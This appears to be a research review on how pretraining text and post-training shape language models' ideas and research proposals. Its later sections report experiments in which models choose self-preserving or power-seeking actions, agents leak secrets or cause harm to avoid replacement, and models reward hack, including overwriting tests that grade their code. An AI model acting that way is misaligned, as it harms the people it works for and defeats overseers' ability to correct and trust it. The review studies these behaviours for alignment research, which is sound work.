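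Early commitment helps explain why random sampling can change the wording of an answer without changing its idea. Once a model has settled on interpretability, most of the later random draws affect only how it describes that idea. This strengthens whichever idea is already most likely. The experiment doesn't show whether that idea was also the base model's most likely one, and it covered one fairly old model and very simple prompts.

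### Different models give similar answers

Models from different companies often propose similar things, which we would not expect if each developer's post-training produced its own ranking. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. For a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

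Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same question will look alike even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still had a similarity score above 0.8. Jiang's group found scores that high two or three times as often, so some real convergence remains after allowing for this effect. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, so how this convergence compares with that among people is unknown.

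The critics also labelled the metaphors by content that can be checked by hand, instead of using similarity scores. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers about time from 15 newer models. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and 23 others appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so these figures show stronger concentration than is typical.

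Similar results appear in tasks closer to planning. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity at a university. Some prompts based on techniques that help people move past their first ideas made the models' ideas more original, but different models still produced similar ideas.

The resemblance could come from shared pretraining text, since companies draw on much of the same web, but it could also come from shared post-training data or from training on text that other companies' models wrote. It therefore counts against the idea that each developer creates its own ranking, but it doesn't show that the common ranking comes from the corpus. People have long compared time to a river, but nobody in this dispute counted how often the training data does so.

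### When rare ideas come out on top

Stories are the clearest case of a finished model often producing what is rare in its corpus. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write 20,000 stories, without specifying a subject. More than half featured a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character named Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" and "Elias", appeared in 88% of the stories.

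The researchers compared these words with the training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table shows how often five of the words appear per million words.

| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
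| clockmaker | 0.0 | 1.4 | 108 |
| fisherman | 7.6 | 9.3 | 62 |

Clockmakers are almost absent from the pretraining fiction, but they appear more often than fishermen in the generated stories. Frequency in the post-training data doesn't explain the order in the generated stories either. Fishermen are also more common than clockmakers in the post-training data, and Elara is twice as common as Elias there but appears half as often in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words.

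These stories do become more common in the later stages of post-training, from 3% of the stories used as example answers to 8% in preference training and 11% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the post-training stories, which would make a lighthouse keeper named Elias a safe choice. They didn't test this explanation by removing the stories and retraining. They also sampled only finished models, so a base model might already favour lighthouses when asked for a story.

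If their explanation is right, post-training can raise a rare idea by penalising its more common rivals. Penalties could similarly change which research proposals a model makes. If a developer discouraged its models from discussing how an AI might escape control, they could become less likely to propose shutdown drills, even if many pretraining documents described such drills.

Post-training can also overturn the corpus's ranking through the models that write the example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the same base model. The Think version was trained on reasoning written by only two other models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at that stage. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% at the same stage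 and another 23 points in preference training. A third version skipped both stages for reinforcement learning alone and kept 93% of the variety.

Because these versions share a base model, pretraining can't explain the differences between them. The results also show that the narrowing doesn't always come from the same post-training method. But they measure variety and don't show which ideas remained. A model that imitates two teachers could pick up the ideas those teachers produce most often, including some that are rare in its own corpus. If the teachers learned from similar text, imitation might instead reinforce the ideas that are most common in that corpus.

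Reasoning before answering did not seem to cause the loss of variety or reverse it. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think version answer without its usual reasoning, its answers were less accurate but hardly more varied. Some of the loss was also desirable, since ranking an idea lower because it doesn't work is evidence of better judgment. On a set of programming problems, more than half of the drop in variety came from the disappearance of wrong answers.

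### How to find out which ranking survives

Researchers could also use Olmo 3's intermediate versions to study this question. They could repeat the earlier test of products and software libraries with climate solutions or safety projects, but count each idea separately in the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data. Prompts should have the same format for every version and include a few worked examples so that the base model can follow the task.

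If post-training keeps the corpus's ranking, the order of proposals should stay close to the order of pretraining counts, and the elasticity should hold steady or rise from one stage to the next. If post-training overturns the ranking, the relationship between proposals and pretraining counts should weaken, and the order should follow something else, such as post-training counts or raters' scores.

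A stronger experiment would vary corpus frequency and post-training independently. Researchers could train two small base models, one on a corpus where idea A is ten times as common as idea B, and the other on a corpus where those frequencies are reversed. They could then post-train one copy of each model with a reward for A and another copy with a reward for neither idea. If the models with neutral post-training still favoured whichever idea was common in their corpus, the corpus's ranking would have survived. If both models rewarded for A favoured A, post-training would have overturned the ranking in the one trained on more of B. Varying the size of the reward would show how much post-training it takes to cancel the tenfold difference in frequency.

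## Do models propose the research that is already most written about?

In 2026, several groups compared research ideas proposed by language models with research by people, and mostly found that the models' ideas cover a narrower range. This fits the repetition view, but a model that kept proposing one obscure project would also have a narrow range. To show that models favour the research that is already most written about, a study would have to compare how often they propose each idea with how much earlier text discusses it. None of the main studies did this, though two published figures that allow a rough check.

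### Combining existing ideas

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started with 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model summarised the main idea and picked out the earlier works that seemed to have inspired it, about six on average. Nine models then each proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. Another model sorted all the ideas, human and machine, into seven categories by the gap they address and seven by the method they use.

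The biggest difference was in "bridge" ideas, which connect separate bodies of work. These made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The gap was wider in machine learning (14% for people and 59–82% for models) than in *Nature Communications* (10% for people and 24–54% for models).

"Integrate" was the main verb in 34% of one-sentence summaries of ideas from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 2% for people's ideas. People's ideas more often replaced one part of an existing method. The two models also used certain concepts repeatedly, such as diffusion policies, a way of generating a robot's actions. They produced 93% of the mentions of that concept, but would have produced two-thirds if people and models had mentioned it at the same rate.

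Chen, Zhao and Cohan say the models propose research by joining a high-frequency technical concept to a nearby one. This suggests a frequency effect, but the researchers did not count how often the concepts appear in a training corpus.

Their own figures suggest that frequency in published papers can't explain the bridge ideas. Bridge ideas made up only 12.1% of the human ideas, less than an equal share among the seven categories (about 14%), so at least one other category must have been more common. If frequency were the only influence on the models, any positive elasticity would keep that category ahead of bridge ideas, yet bridge ideas were the largest category for every model. However, the training corpus also contains rejected papers, grant applications and calls for different fields to work together, where bridge ideas could be more common.

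Dahl (2026), in a comment on the study, objects that published papers are the wrong comparison because they have already been through selection. Bridge ideas are easy to think of, and weak ones are easy to reject, so people may come up with many and publish few. For bridge ideas to be as common among people's first ideas as among the models', they would have to be roughly 6 to 13 times less likely than other ideas to reach publication. That is a large difference, but it can't be ruled out because nobody has collected researchers' first ideas under the same conditions.

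The prompt could also have encouraged bridge ideas, since it described the model as skilled at synthesising ideas and asked it to synthesise the research gap. More neutral wording lowered the share of bridge ideas from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The wording therefore explains little of that share, but both prompts still supplied a few related papers and asked for one idea, which may lead a model to combine the papers.

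Reasoning before answering made the models' ideas less like people's. The share of bridge ideas rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is evidence against the reasoning view's prediction that reasoning keeps a model from defaulting to its usual ideas, though it comes from only two models, and some bridge ideas are good.

### Anticipating what researchers do next

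*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents propose the research that people go on to publish. It covered machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents built on six language models could search the literature up to the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

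A language model broke each idea into parts, such as the problem and the proposed approach, and another judged whether two ideas agreed on each part. The researchers also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. On average, the agents reached 18% of that baseline for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

The table shows the share of 2026 papers that had a match on each part, averaged over the four areas. The agents here chose their own topics.

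| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Motivation | 36% | 11% | 1.9% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Both models matched people's research problems far more often than their approaches, but so did other people, because approaches are more specific. Relative to how often people matched each other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches than on problems, while Llama 4 Scout did slightly better on approaches. The claim that agents can choose what to study but not how to study it therefore fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash better than Llama 4 Scout.

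Generating more proposals helped little. The researchers generated as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more than before, but the match with human ideas rose slowly and stayed well below the human level.

The agents also covered far more of the field when someone else chose their topics. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on 36 kinds of task when it had a free choice, compared with 200 in the 2026 papers. It worked on 125 with assigned topics, and on 192 when agents could also read one another's proposals. In that last condition, the tasks it missed accounted for only 5.5% of the task labels on human papers, but the combinations of task and method it missed accounted for about half of the human total.

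### A rough check against earlier papers

IdeaTaste does not relate its agents' choices to the number of earlier papers on each topic, but its figures for automated research allow a partial comparison. It reports the share of 2025 papers that worked on each common task. For the 2026 papers and the proposals, it reports each task's share of all task labels. Multiplying that share by the average number of labels per document gives the approximate share of documents that worked on the task. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a free choice. Where a task ranked too low to appear in a published list, the table gives the highest share it could have had.

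| Task | 2025 papers | 2026 papers | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking agents | 4.2% | about 15% | about 52% |
| Verifying scientific claims | at most 3.5% | at most 9% | about 50% |
| Safety of AI scientists | at most 3.5% | at most 9% | about 35% |
| Autonomous experiments | 10.9% | about 9% | at most 35% |
| AI scientists in general | 10.0% | about 15% | at most 35% |

The number of 2025 papers on a task didn't determine how often the model proposed it. The model proposed agent benchmarks more often than autonomous experiments, although more papers covered autonomous experiments. The three tasks it proposed most often were all less common in the literature than autonomous experiments, and two of them, including the safety of AI scientists, weren't among the ten most common.

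Judging by these figures, a topic's growth may matter more than the total amount of text about it. Benchmarking agents was becoming much more popular among human researchers too, and the model's proposals exaggerated that trend. But the model may have favoured benchmarks for other reasons. An agent without a laboratory might sensibly prefer a benchmark to a chemistry experiment, and every agent received a description of the field that mentioned benchmarks. The description also mentioned equation discovery, which 10.6% of the 2025 papers studied, but that topic wasn't among the model's three favourites. The check covers one model in one field, and the count of recent papers is only a proxy for the model's training text.

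Showing the agents these frequencies made little difference. When the prompt listed the 100 most common tasks and methods in the 2025 literature, with the share of papers for each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on 39 kinds of task instead of 36. About 46% of its proposals still involved benchmarking agents.

The proposals also rarely repeated earlier papers. The judge found an earlier paper with the same approach for 0.3% of the free-choice proposals, compared with 3.4% of the 2026 papers on automated research. Human research groups often publish follow-ups to their own work, which raises the figure for papers. The result is evidence against copying but not against a frequency effect, because a proposal can use the field's most common ingredients without repeating any one paper.

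The unusual proposals were generally not good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which was which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals with no human match scored 47, while papers with no match among the proposals scored 72. However, the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. Dahl's objection also applies, because many researchers already knew whether their ideas worked when they wrote the papers. Results can be better when agents can test their ideas. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the best method its automated alignment researchers found outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

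### Predicting the hidden experiments in safety papers

Researchers ran a smaller test on AI safety research in August 2026. They took four recent papers, left the main finding of each in place, and hid the follow-up experiments. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI proposed up to 64 experiments per run, with four runs for each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the claims from the papers and judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. To match, a proposal had to vary the same factor in the same way, whatever result it predicted.

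| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Recovered by any model | GPT-5.5, average per run | Claude Fable 5, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its developer's specification during midtraining | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Whether models notice that someone else wrote the start of their answer | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| How pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
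| Bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In the last paper, the models recovered only the most obvious extensions, such as changing the proportion of harmful examples in the training data. The five claims they missed all involved inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. When the researchers revealed one of these claims, three models found the most similar remaining one in about a quarter of their runs, but they never found two of the others.

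The models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested readily connected ideas already in the prompt, whereas here a model had to think of a technique that the prompt did not mention. Low salience could explain this failure, and inoculation prompting probably appears in much less text than changing a data mixture does. But nobody counted how often either appears, and the request for controls and extensions of the experiment shown may have discouraged the connection. The models' other proposals included reasonable experiments that the original researchers happened not to run.

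The results also led to a dispute over memorisation. The researchers had asked each model whether it recognised the papers, and excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from the combined score for the pretraining paper because both said they recognised it. A commenter pointed out that Haiku 4.5 was released before the paper, and that Sonnet 4.6's training data ended too early to include it. The researchers accepted that they had the dates wrong and then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any of the pretraining paper's six authors.

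Three models named four of the five people who wrote the paper on context-dependent behaviour, but these people had also written a well-known earlier paper on a similar subject. Both sides concluded that memorisation probably didn't explain the results. The commenter still thought that asking for a paper's details would be a better test than asking who wrote it. They were more concerned about the small sample and whether the prompts brought out the models' best work.

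The small sample of 36 hidden claims from four papers is a serious limitation, and the averages are imprecise. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, averaged 3.5 claims on the first paper, with a margin of error of 3.3. The difference between 8 out of 8 and 2 out of 7 is too large to dismiss as random variation between runs, but one hard paper can't show which kinds of safety research models generally overlook.

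### Groups of agents and groups of researchers

Several copies of a model may produce fewer distinct ideas when they work together. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics for *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of agents, mostly running DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic and then wrote a joint proposal. Each setting had 50 separate discussions per topic. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. Ten proposals with the same idea would score about 1, and ten unrelated ones about 10.

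Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model judge rated the quality of the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the juniors' proposals. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started with more variety when the agents first wrote down their ideas separately.

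Chen, Tong and colleagues mainly blame the way the agents interact. Pretraining can't explain the difference between the junior and expert groups, because both used the same model. It could still influence which ideas a group settles on, but the scores wouldn't show this because they measure only how much the proposals differ from one another. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in a narrow range under every group structure the researchers tried, which they attribute to its alignment training.

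A model can also give the same suggestion to several people who ask separately. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, had Claude Haiku suggest one research direction to each of 24 researchers, based on a short biography and their paper titles. In two pairs of researchers, both people received nearly the same suggestion, and all four suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis. They describe this as a highly cited theme that models tend to suggest when they know little about a researcher. That would be a frequency effect, but four suggestions are too few to test it.

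More context and some coordination reduced the overlap. In a larger test with 95 researchers, the system used detailed profiles, generated several suggestions for each person, and penalised those that resembled suggestions already given to others. The average similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbour fell from 0.70 to 0.61. A research organisation could similarly assign different topics to its agents instead of letting each one choose.

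### Has published science become narrower?

If many researchers followed models' suggestions, published science might narrow too. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for this narrowing in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much technical terms overlapped between pairs of papers from the same year and discipline.

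In physics and mathematics, topic diversity has stayed almost flat, with no change after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In computer science it has fallen steadily, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Much of the apparent faster narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard text about licences, data and authors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases brought the trends in these fields closer to those in physics and mathematics.

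The wording of the same papers does show the influence of language models. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "emphasize". So researchers seem to have used models for writing without a visible effect on the range of topics.

This is reassuring about science so far, but it is little evidence of what models propose when they choose the topic themselves, because people chose most of the topics in these papers and the data end before the more capable agents of 2026. The measure could also miss a change in the kind of idea proposed. If every physicist began proposing ideas that connect two subfields, but each picked a different pair, their papers could still use very different terms.

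### Other reasons for narrow ideas

Post-training could narrow the research ideas models propose, regardless of how often those ideas appear in the pretraining data. Raters' preference for familiar text could favour safe, recognisable proposals, and bridge ideas may sound ambitious without requiring a risky claim about how something works. The main comparisons with human papers tested only finished assistants, not their base models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the pattern. Chen, Tong and colleagues found less variety in more strongly aligned models, but those models also differed in other ways.

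Shared prompts could make different models look more alike than they are. In Chen, Zhao and Cohan's study, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). This fits the context view, because both models had received the same instructions and the same small set of papers, while the human authors could also draw on failed experiments, conversations and years of reading.

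Models used as judges may also reward some subjects more than others. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to those about surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics and gave relatively high scores to machine learning research. Because the two models disagree, at least one of them is biased, but neither pattern shows a preference for subjects with more text about them.

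A judge biased toward familiar work can distort a study's quality scores without affecting what the models proposed. It narrows proposals if a developer uses its scores in training, or if an agent uses the judge to choose among its own ideas. In IdeaTaste and the test on safety papers, the judges decided whether two ideas matched, so this bias would matter less than errors in matching.

### What a regression on earlier papers would need

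In the closest precedent, *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, researchers asked models to rank genes that might explain a patient's disease. Genes with more submissions to ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, tended to rank higher. This is evidence about which genes models prefer, but a gene may have many submissions because it often causes disease, in which case ranking it highly is sensible.

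A similar analysis of research proposals could add growth and merit to the elasticity formula and fit it across several hundred topics:

log odds of proposing a topic = baseline + *a* × log(earlier documents about it) + recent growth + merit + fit to the request + effect of the model

The researchers would need to fix the list of topics before looking at any proposals, and keep the topics that no model proposed. Otherwise, many rare topics would drop out and the elasticity *a* would look too small. They would also need hundreds of topics, because even a million proposals about ten topics would give them only ten document counts to compare.

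The document counts should come from the model's own training corpus, which is possible with Olmo 3. The equation should include a separate term for growth, because new subjects can be popular before much has been written about them. Citations would be a poor measure of merit, since they partly measure popularity. The agents should make proposals both with and without a search tool, because a search is more likely to return papers on common topics.

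Researchers should give people the same request and record their first ideas rather than their published ones. This would address Dahl's objection and provide a benchmark, since people also follow the literature. If *a* were higher for the models, frequency would influence their proposals more strongly than people's. If *a* were about the same for both, the models' narrower range would need another explanation.

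## Does text about AI change how models choose?

None of the studies of research ideas changed a model's training text, so they couldn't show that the text caused the proposals. Several other experiments did change the training text, using material about how AI systems behave. Most of them concern self-fulfilling misalignment, in which training text that depicts AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking makes models more likely to act that way. These experiments are the closest causal evidence that safety-related text affects a model's choices, although they tested whether models behave well, not which research they choose to do.

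### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version received ordinary text, and another received text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary text plus documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in the documents given to one version and badly in those given to the other. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 1% of the training text.

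The researchers tested the models on 4,174 multiple-choice questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The aligned action respects the wishes of the people in charge. The misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the model's own values. The researchers told the model that it was an AI and asked it to answer with a letter. They averaged the answers over eight prompt formats, which included both orders of the options.

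Other language models wrote the added documents, about 2,800 of each kind for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

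| Training text | Added tokens | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | none | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI, final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 15% |
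| Badly behaved AI, added throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI, final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, reducing their odds by a factor of about eight. The effect on the textbook questions was just as large. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect when added throughout training, and no effect on the textbook questions.

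Filtering alone reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. This is the only comparison in the experiment that tests text people wrote for their own reasons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stories about dangerous AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, so it also removed much neutral technical writing.

Answer position could also explain part of the difference. The researchers presented each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position the most, so its 45% may partly reflect choosing by position rather than content. Choosing by position can't explain scores as far from 50% as 1% or 74%.

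### Late text had more effect than more text

Adding documents only near the end of training changed the models' choices more than adding them throughout, even though it used about a tenth as much text. Half a billion tokens about badly behaved AI in the final stage raised the rate of misaligned choices to 74%, while 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole of training raised it to 51%. An idea's total frequency in the corpus therefore does not by itself determine its influence.

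A frequency elasticity might explain why documents about well-behaved AI had so much more effect than the same amount of text about badly behaved AI. If the web contains few stories about trustworthy AI and many about dangerous AI, an extra 1% of text is a much larger proportional increase for the trustworthy kind. With an elasticity of 1, the eightfold change in the odds from stories of good behaviour would mean that there was seven times as much added text of that kind as existing text. The small change from stories of bad behaviour would mean that there was between three and four times as much existing text of that kind as added text. But the same arithmetic can't explain why a tenth as much text had a larger effect late in training. The elasticity also can't be estimated from these results, because the researchers didn't count the comparable documents already in the corpus and tested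 only one amount of added text at each stage.

The type of document also mattered. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of classic fiction to midtraining, rewritten to include kind and steadfast AI companions, such as an AI friend in *Huckleberry Finn*. The fiction contained more text than the half billion tokens of targeted documents but reduced misaligned choices far less. The researchers suggest this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, and because the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions.

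### What survived post-training

The researchers then post-trained every version the same way, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with documents about well-behaved AI throughout still chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary text (13% versus 35% of the time). The gap in odds shrank from a factor of eight to about 3.5.

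Post-training weakened the effect of documents added late more than the effect of documents added throughout training. Adding documents in the final billion tokens cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 90 in the base model, but by a factor of only three after post-training. Even so, the post-trained model's misalignment score was 15%, close to the 13% that came from adding eleven times as much text throughout training.

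When the researchers added documents about badly behaved AI late in training, the post-trained models still behaved worse than the model trained on ordinary text. When they added them throughout, the post-trained model behaved better, with a rate of bad behaviour of 27% compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to identify and suppress during post-training. If so, more text about a failure could make a finished model less prone to it, contrary to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis.

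After more than 700 million tokens of further training on ordinary multiple-choice and programming exercises, the models kept roughly the same rates of misaligned choices. But when the researchers trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, every version, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

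A model can also score well without any of the added text. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained on none of these documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time. Its pretraining and post-training both differed from those in the experiment, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible for the result.

### The same keywords, opposite effects

Hu, Wright and colleagues ran an experiment at Anthropic that varied what documents said about reward hacking while keeping the frequency of related keywords similar (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that described it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations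 of the behaviour.

The researchers continued training several pretrained models on either documents that said Claude reward hacks or documents that said it doesn't. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses after training on the first set, and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after training on the second. One model showed no increase, and the smallest showed no decrease. But if only the number of mentions mattered, both sets would have produced the same change.

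In the largest model's written reasoning, however, both sets of documents increased reasoning about how to maximise reward, from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% and 2.2% respectively. Some of the documents against reward hacking also discussed maximising reward, presenting following the user's intentions as the best way to do it. A critical article about a safety agenda might likewise make a model more likely to mention the agenda but less likely to choose it.

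Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. Smaller differences in reward hacking and flattery persisted in some versions.

### Characters that post-training selects

One explanation for these results is that models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from descriptions of AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant.

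Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from stories about AI. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

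This account fits the effect of documents about well-behaved AI, which would make a trustworthy Assistant more probable, but it fits the effect of documents about badly behaved AI less well. Marks and colleagues cite Tice's group as finding that documents about badly behaved AI make the finished assistant behave worse, but that happened only when the documents came late in training. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether the underlying model might have goals of its own.

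If the account is right, text about characters who resemble the Assistant should have more influence than text that merely shares its subject. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant. A story about a careful research assistant who chooses to study oversight (ways for people to check what AI systems do) might therefore influence an agent's choice of research more than a technical paper on oversight would. This is an inference that the experiments didn't test.

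### Explaining the reasons behind a preference

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on synthetic text discussing a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave, and then on example conversations.

In the simplest test, two models trained on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one model had received documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had received documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first model preferred affordable options in subjects like art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

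This case is closer to a research preference than a choice between honesty and deception, because good conduct doesn't obviously require either value. Similarly, if a model were trained on a few examples of choosing interpretability projects, the projects it chose later might depend on the reasons it had learned for those examples. If its training documents had praised interpretability for not relying on a model's own account of itself, the model might also favour other methods that don't rely on it.

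The researchers then tested agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking company secrets. Training on example conversations and 41 million tokens of documents about a spec that explains why self-preservation can distort judgment cut the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left rates of 48% and 14%, respectively. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rate as much as the combination did.

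However, models may not need the documents if they train on enough examples. As the researchers increased the number of examples with written reasoning from 1,250 to 80,000, the rate for Qwen3-32B approached zero with or without the spec documents. Post-training could therefore have more influence than the documents, though a harder test might still show a difference between models trained with and without them.

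Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the content of the specs while keeping the amount of training text constant. They compared three specs with the same five rules, where one gave only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules. With only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values reduced it to 2%. A safety agenda that explains its reasons might therefore influence a model more than an equally long list of projects, at least if later training includes relevant examples.

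### Larger models and longer training

The most direct follow-up to Tice and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had less encouraging results. It used 230,000 of the original documents, about 340 million tokens, and three copies of a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training with reinforcement learning but no safety training.

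On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment. The copies' average scores did not differ significantly on realistic tests of agents, which included impossible programming tasks that can lead a model to cheat.

In the chat tests, both copies trained with extra documents scored at least as well as the one without, including on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. In most of these tests, it made little difference whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model. If so, this result comes closer than anything in the original experiment to showing an effect of the amount of text alone. But the documents also discussed why an AI might choose or avoid each action, so they may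 have contained useful reasoning however the AI behaved.

One of the original researchers read the results more favourably, noting that the differences on questions close to the added text had survived heavy reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, now aims to find starting points for reinforcement learning that keep a model aligned until the end of training.

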